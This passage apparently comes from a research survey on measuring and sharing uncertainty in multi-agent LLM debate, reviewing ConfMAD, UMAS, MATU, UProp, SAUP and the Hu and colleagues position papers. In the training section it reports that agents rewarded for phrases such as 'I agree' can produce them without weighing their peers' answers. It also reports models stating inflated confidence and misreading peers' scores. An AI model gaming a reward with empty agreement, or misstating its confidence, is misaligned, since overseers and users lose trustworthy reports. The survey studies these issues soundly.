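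Debate does less well when compared with a single model. Phi-4 alone beat every version of the debate on BIGGSM. On MMLU, the pair scored almost four points below Llama alone when debating without confidence, and a little over one point above it once confidence was added. In a smaller test with three agents, confidence still helped, but by less.

Lin and Hooi also measured what they call the win rate, which is how often the right agent was the more confident one in disagreements where one agent was right and the two confidences differed. Chance would give 50%. Unlike AUROC, which compares right and wrong answers to different questions, the win rate compares two agents on the same question, as a listener has to do.

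When GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 disagreed on MMLU, the correct agent had the higher raw token confidence 61% of the time before the debate and 27% of the time after one round. The disagreements that remained may well have been on harder questions, but a listener who trusted the raw confidence would have done worse than chance. Platt scaling raised these win rates to 67% and 58%, and the system's accuracy from 80.1% to 83.5%. On BIGGSM, it raised the win rate before the debate from 22% to 82%.

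That improvement is possible because each model has its own mapping, so recalibration can change the order of scores between two models. Within a single model, Platt scaling with a positive slope never changes the order. Suppose that one model is right 60% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, and another is right 80% of the time when it reports 85%. The first model's raw score is higher, but recalibration puts the second model ahead. Recalibration can therefore do more for a debate between different models than for a score on one system's final answers.

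Recalibration also held up better during the debate than one might expect, given that the mappings were fitted to first-round answers. In the last round, token confidence had an ECE between 0.5 and 7.1 points with Platt scaling, against 18 to 39 points without recalibration. Stated confidence was less dependable, with an ECE of up to 22.6 points even after Platt scaling.

A bad mapping, however, can make the system less accurate. When Lin and Hooi applied histogram binning to stated confidence on BIGGSM with Phi-4, the correct agent was the more confident one in 27% of disagreements before the debate and in none of the 26 that remained after one round. The system's accuracy was 67.5%, lower than when the agents shared no confidence. A low win rate doesn't always reduce accuracy. On BBH with Phi-4, raw token confidence had win rates of only 55% and 46%, yet the system was as accurate as with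 Platt scaling.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, use a fixed mapping modelled on ReConcile's instead of fitting one. It turns stated confidence of 80% or more into 80%, 60% to just under 80% into 60%, and anything below 30% into 30%. This limits overstated confidence and needs no labelled examples, but it makes 81% and 99% indistinguishable and applies the same adjustment to overconfident and cautious models. Their tests also give a reason not to rely on self-ratings. The average score over eight sets of questions was 62.1% when self-rated confidence decided which peers each agent would read, and 66.7% when the agents rated one another instead.

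### Training agents to state confidence and to use it

Zhu and colleagues object that DebUnc and ConfMAD attach confidence scores to replies without ensuring that the agents use them well. They used reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely, to train Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both to give these scores and to use them well.

In the first stage, the model answers a question and states a confidence from 0 to 10, which the training procedure converts to a probability w. Up to a scaling factor, the reward is

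z ln w + (1 − z) ln(1 − w),

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model does best under this rule if it reports its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 70% earns −0.61 on average, while reporting 90% earns −0.76 and reporting 50% earns −0.69. Boasting costs more than modesty here because the penalty for a confident mistake is severe.

In the second stage, the model reads other agents' answers and confidences, revises its own, and is rewarded for both a right answer and good calibration. This reward does not measure whether the model gave its peers' confidences the proper weight. The hope is that a model that does so will be right more often. At first the agents stopped discussing their peers and wrote only an answer, so Zhu and colleagues added a reward for expressions such as "I agree" and "skeptical". This brought the discussion back, but a model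 can write "I agree" without having considered its peers' answers or confidences.

On hard questions, the training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 58% to 75% for Qwen and from 64% to 76% for Llama, with almost no change in accuracy. Calibration improved less, and ECE was still 15 to 17 points.

Zhu and colleagues then ran debates with five agents and five rounds on six sets of questions. The trained agents beat plain debate on all six sets with both Qwen and Llama, by 1.1 to 8.4 points. Plain debate is a weak baseline, though, because it often did worse than a simple majority vote on the agents' first answers. Compared with that vote, the trained agents gained an average of 1.3 points with Qwen and 2.5 with Llama, although with Llama they scored slightly lower on one set.

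Some of this gain could come from training on similar questions rather than from confidence. The best check is to compare against a version that Zhu and colleagues trained to combine answers without a reward for confidence. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the version with confidence scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons, and its average lead across all 12 was about 1.4 points. Confidence seems to help, but by much less than the comparison with plain debate suggests.

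Their theoretical argument explains when it should help. They start from an existing mathematical model of debate in which an agent's belief in the right answer, p, moves towards the share of support that this answer receives from the group, q:

new p = λ × old p + (1 − λ) × q,

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is larger the more firmly the agent holds its belief. If every agent has a 60% chance of giving the right answer and every reply counts equally, q is also 60% on average, so debate changes nothing in expectation. Now weight each reply by its confidence, and let right replies have an average confidence of 8 and wrong ones 4. In a large group, the right answer then gets 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 units of support against 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so q is 75% and beliefs drift towards the truth.

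If the wrong replies instead have a confidence of 8 and the right ones 4, q falls to 43% and the debate makes the group worse. Zhu and colleagues assume that higher confidence goes with being right, and they acknowledge that poor calibration could undermine this. The 27% win rate in ConfMAD suggests the assumption can fail badly partway through a debate. Zhu and colleagues also assume that agents weight replies in proportion to confidence, which the agents in DebUnc did not reliably do even when their prompts included perfect confidence scores.

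### Debaters that both expect to win

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against trusting stated confidence during a debate. Ten models argued for and against six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one privately stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100.

In a debate, overconfidence is visible even if nobody judges who won. Only one side can win, so the two debaters' estimates of their own chances should add up to about 100%, and so average about 50%. A strong rebuttal may give one debater good reason to become more confident, but its opponent should then become less confident by a similar amount.

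Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four settings. In three of them, both sides were the same model.

| Setting | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Same model, told that the odds are even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Same model, bets shown to both sides | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

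The debaters were overconfident before they read the other side's arguments, and became more so as they read them. Telling them that their chance of winning was exactly 50% brought their average opening confidence down to 50.0%, but it still rose to 57.1%. Individual models also opened at different levels, with GPT-4o mini at 57% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36%.

The last row matters most for the view that agents should tell one another how sure they are, because there both debaters could see each other's bets. If a debater bets 75 and sees that its opponent did too, it has evidence that at least one of them is wrong. Yet confidence rose almost exactly as much as when the bets were private, and a third of the debates still ended with both sides above 75%.

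Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of American college debaters who put their chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did. The ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

A contest probably inflates confidence more than a cooperative debate does. The debaters had to defend an assigned side and couldn't change their minds, whereas an agent in DebUnc or ConfMAD can adopt a better answer. They were also predicting whether they would win, which depends on the judge as well as the merits of the case. In a cooperative debate, rising confidence may be reasonable. If three agents reach the answer "atrophy" by separate reasoning, all three should become surer, and their confidences don't have to add up to 100%.

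The constraint applies again when cooperating agents disagree. If, after both have read the same replies, B still has 90% confidence in hypertrophy and A has 85% in atrophy, at least one of them must be overconfident, just as in a contest. Models can also state inflated confidence without a contest. Before recalibration, the confidences that Lin and Hooi's three models stated in the first round, when they had no opponent, had an ECE of 14 to 29 points on MMLU, BBH and MATH. The general overconfidence therefore carries over to cooperative debate, but the steady rise from round to round may not. To find out, researchers would have to track stated confidence through cooperative debates on questions with known answers, and separate the rounds in which agents saw new evidence from those in which they saw only repetition.

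### Where the exchange can fail

An exchange of confidences can go wrong at three points, and most of the remedies help with only one of them.

The confidence an agent reports may be wrong. Fitted recalibration and the first stage of Zhu and colleagues' training both address this, as does a prompt Prasad and Nguyen tried, which asked debaters to consider why their opponent might win. With that prompt, confidence rose by only 3 points over the debate, compared with 11 in ordinary debates between copies of one model. None of these remedies ensures that the agent receiving the better number will use it sensibly.

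A separate problem is that the listening agent can misuse the confidence scores it receives. The best evidence of this is the gap between the prompt and the attention channel in DebUnc. A small example appears in a debate that Lin and Hooi print as a success, about which crops the Yangshao culture of ancient China grew. GPT-4o mini first gives an answer that includes maize, then switches when Llama points out that maize came from the Americas. In its last reply, GPT-4o mini justifies the switch partly by Llama's "high confidence score of 92", but Llama's scores in that debate were 85 and 84. The error did no harm because the maize argument was sound, but it shows that an agent may misread the numbers it is given. Attention scaling avoids this problem because the agent never has to interpret a number. Training agents on debates may reduce it. Recalibration doesn't help, because an agent can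 misread an accurate number as easily as an inaccurate one.

A confident agent that is wrong can persuade the others even when confidence scores are accurate and the other agents take them into account. When 80% confidence is accurate, one in five of those answers is wrong, and a group that follows confidence will adopt those too. After Platt scaling, the wrong agent was still more confident in a third of the initial MMLU disagreements between GPT-4o mini and Phi-4. Better discrimination between right and wrong answers makes such cases rarer, but attention scaling makes each one worse because it amplifies the confident reply whether or not it is right.

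The remedies for this last problem mostly involve something other than confidence. Sun and colleagues limit which peers each agent reads, using a formula that also counts how far two agents' views differ, so the others don't all automatically read a confident agent. Zhu and colleagues draw ten first answers instead of five and start the debate with the five most varied. With Qwen, this raised the share of debates in which at least one agent began with the right answer from 79% to 91%. The agents can still abandon the right answer during the discussion, and the last round may then look just like a success, with every agent giving the same answer with high confidence.

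## The case for scoring the whole interaction

In the third view, the score should cover the whole run, including the recorded messages from earlier rounds and not only the final answer, even when the last round looks like a success. This is because uncertainty arises in individual agents and spreads as they read one another's messages.

The first round matters most to this argument because the agents have not yet influenced one another. In the invented kidney example, agent B was uncertain between two answers until it read two replies supporting the wrong one. A score that includes B's first reply retains some of that early uncertainty. If the system has stored its token probabilities, it can score every message without further model calls.

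Most of the evidence on whether the extra messages improve the score in practice comes from two methods, UMAS and MATU. UMAS needs a single run, and MATU compares ten.

### How UMAS scores a run

UMAS, the method of Li and colleagues, starts with the log-probability of each message:

c = ln P(message | everything its writer has read)

Log-probabilities are negative, and a value closer to zero means more confidence. Averaging them over all messages and reversing the sign gives an uncertainty score for the run. Li and colleagues test this plain average separately from their full method, which adjusts every value from round 2 onward before averaging, according to how confident the agent's peers were.

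Let d be the adjusted confidence. In round 1 the agents haven't read anything from their peers, so d equals c. From round 2 on, UMAS compares agent i with each peer j whose message it has just read, using their adjusted confidences from the previous round:

gap = (d_j − d_i) / d_i

Because d_i is negative, the gap is negative if the peer was more confident than the agent and positive if the peer was less confident. Dividing by d_i expresses the difference as a proportion, which Li and colleagues intend to be comparable across prompts, datasets and models.

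The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), then turns each gap into a number between 0 and 1. Averaging these numbers over the peers and subtracting the result from 1 gives a trust weight:

trust = 1 − average of σ(gap)

The agent's new confidence is a mixture of its old confidence and the log-probability of the message it has just written:

new d = (1 − trust) × old d + trust × c

If its peers were confident, the new message counts for more. If they were unsure, UMAS mostly keeps the agent's earlier confidence, so that weak advice can't change it much. The score for the run is the average over all messages, with the sign reversed:

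U(run) = −(average of d)

Take two agents and two rounds. The agents' first messages have log-probabilities of −10 and −5, and their second messages both have −4.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, round 1 | −10 | −5 |
| Gap to the peer | −0.5 | 1 |
| σ(gap) | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Trust weight | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Log-probability, round 2 | −4 | −4 |
| Adjusted confidence, round 2 | −6.3 | −4.7 |

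The system's uncertainty is (10 + 5 + 6.3 + 4.7)/4, or 6.5. The plain average would be 5.75, because it includes the full rise in both agents' confidence. A score based only on either agent's last message would be 4.

Li and colleagues' formula can't produce the case of full trust they describe, in which the trust weight approaches 1 and the confidence follows the current message. The gap equals d_j/d_i − 1, and both d values are negative, so their ratio is positive and the gap is always above −1. That keeps σ(gap) above 0.27 and the trust weight below 0.73, so at least 27% of the old confidence always remains. The weight can still approach 0, and it falls to 0.02 when a peer's log-probability is five times as far from zero as the agent's own.

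### What the trust weight responds to

Longer messages usually have lower log-probabilities, so the trust weight depends partly on how much each agent wrote. Two debates that Li and colleagues print in full show this effect.

In one debate, on a question about the advantages of multicellular organisms, the third agent repeats a correct answer and its log-probability falls from −13.05 to −41.02. All three agents chose the right option in round 1, with log-probabilities of −43, −13 and −13.05. The third agent's trust weight in round 2 is 0.29, so its adjusted confidence falls only to −21.16. Li and colleagues present this as protection against a penalty for wordiness. But the third agent's weight is low because the first agent's explanation was long. Although the first agent had given the same correct answer, its log-probability of −43 made it count as an unreliable peer.

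The other question is how many transactions would maximise the interest on $10,000 of bonds at 10% if each transaction costs $5. The answer key gives 10. In round 1 the agents answered 5, 10 and 20, with log-probabilities of −144.25, −262.37 and −59.67, so the right answer had the lowest confidence. The third agent then changed its answer from 20 to 10 in a message with a log-probability of −182.83. Its trust weight is 0.11, so its adjusted confidence of −73.69 gives almost nine tenths of the weight to its confidence in 20, an answer it no longer holds.

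The equations don't depend on what the agents answered. If A and C write "atrophy" and B writes "hypertrophy", UMAS gives the same score as if all three had agreed, provided the log-probabilities are the same. Disagreement can affect the score only indirectly, for example by making later messages longer or less predictable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that UMAS can't detect a confident mistake that all the agents share, because no peer disagrees with it, but the formula has no term for open disagreement either.

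### How well UMAS finds errors

Li and colleagues tested UMAS on debates with three agents and on DyLAN with four, running both for three rounds. They drew 200 questions from each of five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AQUA-RAT (algebra), MedMCQA, MBPP (short Python programs) and GSM-Hard (school arithmetic with large numbers). They compared UMAS with eight final-answer scores, four of which they also tried on condensed answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the ten combinations of system and benchmark.

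| | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best final-answer score | 63.0% | 64.9% | 68.9% |
| Plain average over all messages | 70.3% | 71.5% | 73.1% |
| UMAS | 74.9% | 74.0% | 75.8% |

For Llama and GPT-4o mini, Li and colleagues report that UMAS gains an average of 10.5 points over the final-answer score with the best average for each model. Another final-answer score often beat that one in a particular setting. Against the best of the twelve in each of the 20 settings, the average gain is about 6.5 points. This second comparison gives the older scores an advantage, since a user wouldn't know in advance which one to pick.

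UMAS lost to at least one final-answer score in three of the 20 settings:

| Setting | UMAS | Best final-answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, DyLAN, MBPP | 57.0% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, debate, MMLU-Pro | 74.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, DyLAN, MedMCQA | 72.3% | 72.7% |

In five more settings, UMAS won by less than two points. With 50 wrong answers and 150 right ones, an AUROC of this size has a standard error of about four points, so these eight results are close to ties. The large wins are harder to dismiss. On MMLU-Pro with DyLAN and Llama, for example, UMAS reached 83.7%, compared with 63.6% for the best final-answer score. Errors in marking the answers don't explain the advantage either. Li and colleagues scored the four short-answer benchmarks under seven definitions of a correct answer, and UMAS led the best final-answer score by at least eight points under all seven.

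#### Does debate make the older scores worse?

Li and colleagues compared debate with a single model on the same questions by treating the first agent's first reply in each debate as the single model's answer. Across three models and five benchmarks, debate was more accurate in 14 of 15 cases and equally accurate in the other, with an average gain of 2.6 points. However, standard scores had a lower AUROC on the system's final output.

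This finding is consistent with the transcript inflating confidence, but there is another possible explanation. Debate probably corrects many of the mistakes that the agents were least sure of, which are the easiest for a score to detect. The remaining errors would be harder to detect even if the score worked as well as before. Comparing AUROCs only on questions where the debate left the answer unchanged would help separate the two explanations.

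#### What averaging contributes

Most of the improvement comes from using all the messages, without any adjustment for peers. Li and colleagues also averaged the older scores over every message of the run, and all of them improved. These are some of the results, averaged over the 20 settings for Llama and GPT-4o mini:

| Score | Final answer only | Average over all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 62.1% | 70.9% |
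| Perplexity | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| Semantic entropy, condensed answers | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Semantic entropy, full answers | 49.4% | 50.3% |

This finding and that of *Every Response Counts* are compatible because they use different calculations. Li and colleagues scored each message separately and averaged the results. *Every Response Counts* found that including all the messages usually lowered the AUROC of the eigenvalue score, which pools the messages and measures how much they differ. With that score, two agents doing different parts of a task can look like two agents who disagree.

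Li and colleagues conclude that a run in which the agents had to correct a mistake is riskier than one that was right from the start. When UMAS used only the adjusted confidences from the last round, its average AUROC fell from 74.5% to 72.7%. This is modest evidence, because the difference is small and those confidences still include a share of the earlier ones.

#### Do the peers' confidences matter?

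Adjusting for peers improved on the plain average in 17 of the 20 settings, but another of Li and colleagues' tests casts doubt on whether the trust weight is useful. They replaced the sigmoid with five other functions and got similar results. One was softmax, which turns the gaps into shares that add up to 1. In a three-agent debate each agent has two peers, so the average share is always one half and, by the published formula, so is the trust weight, regardless of how confident the peers were.

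| Average AUROC over four debate benchmarks | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 73.7% | 70.7% |
| UMAS with the sigmoid | 74.9% | 72.8% |
| UMAS with softmax | 75.3% | 73.0% |

The constant weight did at least as well as the one that depends on the peers. With two peers, softmax and another of the five functions should both give a weight of exactly one half, but their results differ slightly, so the code may differ from the published formulas in some detail. If the formulas are right, the benefit in debates comes from something simpler than dependence on the peers. The adjustment may help mainly because it emphasises what the agents wrote before they had read one another. With a constant weight of one half and three rounds, messages from the first round account for 58% of the score, those from the second for 25% and those from the third for 17%. Scoring the first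 round alone would test this explanation, but Li and colleagues did not include that among the six ways of combining messages they compared.

#### How much is length?

Agents may write more when a question is hard. To find out how much length matters, Li and colleagues used the number of tokens as an uncertainty score. Its average AUROC was 66.3%, higher than that of any of the twelve final-answer scores. Counting tokens doesn't require access to probabilities, so anyone who proposes a more elaborate score should first show that it beats the token count.

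UMAS outperforms length alone. When Li and colleagues sorted answers into four groups by length and compared only those in the same group, UMAS's AUROC fell from 74.5% to 69.3%, against 61.1% for the best final-answer score and 56.0% for length. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens gave a similar result, 70.0%. Length therefore explains part of UMAS's performance, but more than half of its lead over the final-answer scores remains after either correction.

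#### Choosing between runs, calibration and limits

Li and colleagues also used the scores to choose an answer. They ran each GPT-4o mini system five times and kept the run with the lowest uncertainty. On AQUA-RAT, choosing by UMAS raised the accuracy of debate from 83.7% to 96.3%. Most of the gain didn't depend on UMAS, because choosing among the same five runs by one of the final-answer scores reached 93.7%. Their table doesn't include a majority vote over the five runs, which would be another natural comparison. The main practical advantage of UMAS is that it adds little computation, about a seventh of a millisecond for a debate that takes 84 seconds. Choosing among five runs loses that advantage because it takes five times the computation.

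In Llama debates on four benchmarks, UMAS had an average ECE of 8.8 points, compared with 15.7 for the best final-answer score. These figures depend on the method used to convert log-probabilities to percentages.

UMAS can't run on models whose providers hide token probabilities. Li and colleagues have not tested it on systems in which an agent might misreport its confidence or is assigned to find fault.

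### MATU: comparing ten runs

*Every Response Counts*, a paper from the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, presents MATU (multi-agent tensor uncertainty), a method that needs only the text of the messages. The multi-agent system answers the same question ten times, and MATU measures how hard it is to describe all ten runs with a few shared patterns.

A small model first turns every message, including tool results, into an embedding, which is a list of 256 numbers. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Each agent's embeddings from one run form a matrix with one row per message. Agents write different numbers of messages in different runs, so the matrices have different heights and together form a ragged tensor.

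PARAFAC2, a standard method for such data, approximates every matrix E with R patterns:

E ≈ A × D × Bᵀ

B contains the patterns and is the same for all agents and runs. D gives the strength of each pattern in this agent's part of this run, and A gives its strength in each message. Only A has to change size with the number of messages. The loss L_R measures the difference between the real matrices and their approximations, and MATU adds up the losses for different numbers of patterns:

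U = L_1 + L_2 + … + L_Rmax

In a simple example, each of ten runs has one message, and each message's embedding has two numbers. If seven runs have the embedding (1, 0) and three have (0, 1), a single pattern can reproduce the seven but not the three, and the loss is √3, or 1.73. Two patterns reproduce all ten with no loss, so the total is 1.73. The total would be 0 if all ten runs were the same and 2.24 if they split evenly.

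*Every Response Counts* describes the loss as equivalent to variance, the average squared distance of the runs from their consensus, but when runs have several messages, the loss also depends on how much the messages vary within a run. For example, suppose two runs are identical, each with the message (1, 0) followed by (0, 1). The variance between the runs is zero, but the loss is √2, or about 1.41, because one pattern can't reproduce both messages. A long task with many distinct steps could therefore look uncertain even if the agents did it the same way every time.

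In one printed example, the system found the distance between two points correctly in all ten runs, although some runs were wordy and others included a mistake that an agent then corrected. MATU still gave a low uncertainty of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for the eigenvalue score on all messages.

MATU had the highest AUROC in all 27 combinations of system, model and question set. Its lead over the best alternative in each combination ranged from 0.8 to 17.3 points and averaged 4.6. The AUROCs themselves are still low:

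| Score | Average AUROC over the 27 combinations |
|---|---|
| Eigenvalue score on the ten final answers | 57.2% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 59.2% |
| MATU | 64.8% |

The patterns can sometimes show what went wrong. In one mathematics problem, the assistant agent had to add the distinct possible values of three digits, but in some runs it added the digits of every solution. One pattern had an average strength of 1.15 in the wrong runs and 0.50 in the correct ones, and the messages in which it was strongest contained this mistake. *Every Response Counts* treats the result as preliminary. To find the mistake, someone had to read the messages and know which runs were wrong.

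MATU needs ten complete runs per question, or 90 model calls for a nine-call debate, plus embedding and decomposition, which take relatively little compute. The quality of the score also depends on the embedding model, which may miss fine distinctions in a specialised field. But MATU works with models that provide only text. The published AUROCs can't establish whether it finds errors better than UMAS, because these tests didn't compare the two methods directly, and the systems, models and most of the questions were different.

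### Uncertainty that passes from step to step

UMAS and MATU each give a run a single uncertainty score. Other work examines how much of the uncertainty at each step comes from earlier steps. So far, it mainly covers single agents that take several steps, such as searching an encyclopedia before answering.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of step t into two parts:

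H(step t) = H(step t | all earlier steps) + Σ I(step t; step i | steps between them)

H is entropy. The first term is the step's own uncertainty, which remains once the earlier steps are fixed. The sum is the uncertainty inherited from those earlier steps. Each I is a mutual information term, which measures how much knowing one earlier step would reduce the uncertainty about this one.

Suppose that an agent answering the kidney question first looks up either "kidney" or "bladder", with equal probability. After "kidney" it answers atrophy 90% of the time, and after "bladder" it answers hypertrophy 90% of the time. Before the lookup is chosen, the two answers are equally likely and the entropy of the answer is 0.69 nats. After the choice, it is 0.33. The difference, about 0.37, is inherited from the choice of lookup. If the agent looks up "bladder", a score on the final step gives only 0.33,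 because the agent then gives the same wrong answer, hypertrophy, 90% of the time.

Computing the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every path the agent could have taken. UProp instead samples ten paths and, at every step of each path, ten alternative actions. It then uses a simple comparison of wording to measure how much the alternatives at earlier steps differ from the action the agent took. The more they differ, the more uncertainty it estimates that later steps inherit.

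This shortcut does not measure whether the earlier choice affected the later step. If the agent answered atrophy 90% of the time whichever article it looked up, the true mutual information would be zero, but UProp's estimate would not change, because the two search terms would be just as different. Duan and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the right value if similar earlier actions lead to similar later ones, but a sample of ten actions may contain few that are similar enough.

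The researchers tested UProp with five models on tasks in a Linux operating system and on questions that require several facts. Its average AUROC was 77.1% on the Linux tasks and 62.8% on the questions, compared with 74.8% and 59.3% for the best older score averaged over the steps. When they removed the inherited part, the AUROC on the Linux tasks fell by 4.4 to 6.7 points. That drop probably overstates the inherited part's value, because the older score that reached 74.8% also measures only each step's own uncertainty and was just 2.3 points behind the full method.

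A simpler approach is to give some steps more weight than others. *SAUP* (2024) measures the entropy of each step, multiplies it by a weight for the agent's situation at that point, and combines the results. Suppose an agent has an entropy of 0.9 while it decides which file to delete and 0.2 while it writes a summary. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 0.76. If the two entropies were swapped, the total would be 0.34.

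The weights are hard to set. SAUP can learn them with a hidden Markov model, which uses what happens at each step to infer a state that nobody observes directly. *SAUP* acknowledges that this requires hand-labeled examples, that the labels may contain errors, and that the weights may not carry over to complex situations. A poor estimate at a single step also makes the total worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* avoids some of this work by using signals from the provider's interface and setting the weights for different actions by rule of thumb.

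SAUP did poorly when *Every Response Counts* applied it to groups of agents. Over the 18 combinations with open models, its average AUROC was 55.7% with one run and 57.8% with ten, compared with 66.7% for MATU. In the geometry example where all ten runs were correct, SAUP gave an uncertainty of 0.88 because the entropy of the wordier runs accumulated over their extra steps. SAUP was designed for one agent, so these results mainly show that it doesn't transfer easily to groups.

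All four methods were also tested on models well behind the frontier of 2026, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to stronger models. The newest is Qwen 3.5-9B, a small model from February 2026, and most of the others date from 2024 or 2025. MATU's average AUROC was only 61.0% with GPT-4o, the largest of its three models. With Qwen 3.5-9B, the advantage of UMAS depended on the system. In DyLAN, UMAS averaged 73.3%, against 61.8% for the log-probability of the model's most probable final answer. In debates, UMAS averaged 78.2%, against 76.0% for the same baseline, so scoring the whole run was little better than scoring the final answer.

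## The case for traceable uncertainty with proven bounds

UMAS and MATU can rank runs by how doubtful they look, but neither provides a bound on how often a low-scoring run will be wrong, and neither can reliably show which message introduced a mistake. The most demanding of the four views is that a responsible system needs both a proven bound on errors and a way to trace them. Nine computer scientists at the universities of Liverpool and Southampton argued for this view in February 2025, in *Position* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), and again in October, in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025). In both papers they argued for a design but did not build or test one.

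### Responsibility, agreement and alignment

Hu and colleagues define responsibility as a system's ability to stay aligned with human values while it achieves its goals. Responsibility has to last from design through maintenance, so a test before release is not enough, and it has to rest on measurements that people can check and trace.

They use "alignment" for the relation between one model and an outside standard, such as an ethical norm, a user's intention or the requirements of a task. "Agreement" includes that relation and also requires the agents to understand one another's messages in the same way, coordinate what they do, and reach joint decisions that people have reason to trust. This is stricter than the usual meaning in work on debate, where agents agree if they give the same answer. If A, B and C all answer "hypertrophy" to the kidney question, they agree in the usual sense, but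 their joint decision is still wrong.

The paper's example comes from self-driving cars. One agent sends the warning "slow down due to road conditions", and the agents that receive it interpret it differently. One might ease off while another brakes hard. Each could be following its own instructions correctly, so testing either car alone would reveal no fault. A group may also settle on a different plan depending on which agent proposes first.

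### One measure for unlike agents

In discussing methods such as DebUnc, Hu and colleagues also claim that a badly chosen uncertainty measure can undermine agreement among different kinds of agents. They offer no experiment to support this.

In a hypothetical example, two models are each right 80% of the time. One writes in a formulaic style and has an average token entropy of 0.2, while the other varies its wording and has an entropy of 0.4. Even if entropy ranks each model's own answers well, a system that weights replies by the inverse of their entropy would give the formulaic model two thirds of the weight, although both are equally accurate.

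DebUnc's tests can't show whether this happens, because its agents were copies of one model. The ConfMAD tests are more informative because they paired different models. Sharing raw or badly fitted confidences sometimes made a pair slightly less accurate than sharing none. A well-fitted mapping for each model greatly reduced this problem, and such a mapping requires no proof about the system as a whole. However, these tests measured only accuracy, not whether the agents interpreted one another's confidences in the same way.

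### The ten application areas

Hu and colleagues chose ten application areas and graded one published example from each to show how little current systems do. They also graded the examples on security, and none got any credit.

| Area | Agreement | Uncertainty | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | partial | none | partial |
| Industrial automation | partial | none | partial |
| Embodied agents (robots) | partial | none | none |
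| Scientific discovery | partial | partial | partial |
| Debate | partial | partial | partial |
| Gaming | partial | partial | none |
| Simulation of societies | full | none | full |
| Financial trading | partial | none | none |
| Recommender systems | partial | none | none |
| Simulation of disease | partial | none | partial |

The partial grades for uncertainty come with the notes "post-hoc uncertainty scoring" for scientific discovery and "limited uncertainty measure" for debate and gaming. The graded systems do less than these notes suggest.

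The scientific example is SciAgents, which Ghafarollahi and Buehler (2024) applied to biologically inspired materials. According to *AI-Supervisor* (2026), which describes a rival system, SciAgents picks random paths through a network of concepts from scientific papers. Four agents (Ontologist, Scientist 1, Scientist 2 and Critic) then turn a path into a research proposal of about 8,100 words. The system doesn't carry out the research. According to an MIT article, the Critic also lists the proposal's strengths and weaknesses, and other agents search the literature to judge whether the idea is feasible and new. Hu and colleagues don't identify the score they had in mind, but these checks are the most likely candidates. They don't measure uncertainty in the sense of a chance of error, because a proposal can be new and feasible and still be wrong.

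*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a debate system in which two debaters argue for opposite answers. After each round, a judge rules true or false on whether they have found the correct solution. The debate ends when the judge accepts a solution. If it has accepted none after three rounds, it extracts an answer from the transcript. On 200 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers, the system raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 26% to 37%. Most of its answers were still wrong, and a true-or-false ruling can't show how doubtful each one was. Liang and colleagues measured disagreement between rounds, but by hand and only to compare debate with a single model revising its own work.

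Unlike most uncertainty scores, the judge's ruling does have the advantage of affecting the run. Liang and colleagues found that translations were worse when debates ran for a fixed number of rounds than when the judge could end them early.

Their tests are also relevant to the worry about unlike agents. GPT-4 judged 200 debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4's translation won 136 times and lost 52 when it argued the negative side, and won 120 and lost 77 when it argued the affirmative. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the judge's own model, but GPT-4 was also the better translator, which may explain why it won more often.

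*LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes the gaming example, an environment for the strategy game StarCraft II. A Commander agent sends orders to agents that control groups of soldiers, while a Developer agent tells a Builder what to construct. At every step an agent receives a description of the game, then writes an analysis, a strategy, messages and actions. The description can include twelve kinds of text, such as the health of nearby units and errors in the previous actions, but none is an estimate of uncertainty. The main measures are the win rate and the value of enemy units destroyed relative to the agents' own losses. The win rate measures performance over many games, so an agent can't tell from it whether its next order is likely to be a mistake.

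The games illustrate the coordination problem. With two agents and simplified commands, GPT-4o mini won 6 of 12 games at the fourth of seven difficulty levels. When separate agents controlled the soldiers or placed the buildings, it won no games at the third level or above. The separate agents also had to choose from more complicated actions, so poor coordination explains only part of the difference.

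The grades are Hu and colleagues' own judgement, and one example is little evidence about a whole area. For debate, they graded a system from 2023, although elsewhere in the paper they discuss DebUnc, which uses uncertainty far more. Their example for financial trading is a study of whether agents collude in a simulated market, so its lack of safeguards is weak evidence about real trading systems. The table is fair evidence that builders of multi-agent systems have often ignored uncertainty, but it can't show how common this is.

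### What they demand

In both papers, Hu and colleagues call for carrying uncertainty through the network of agents and proving a limit on how far the agents can drift from the facts. In February they also called for scalable certification procedures, supported by automated assurance cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). In October they instead called for a model of the system's states that can monitor it while it runs. They don't work out the details, but small examples show what these proposals would involve.

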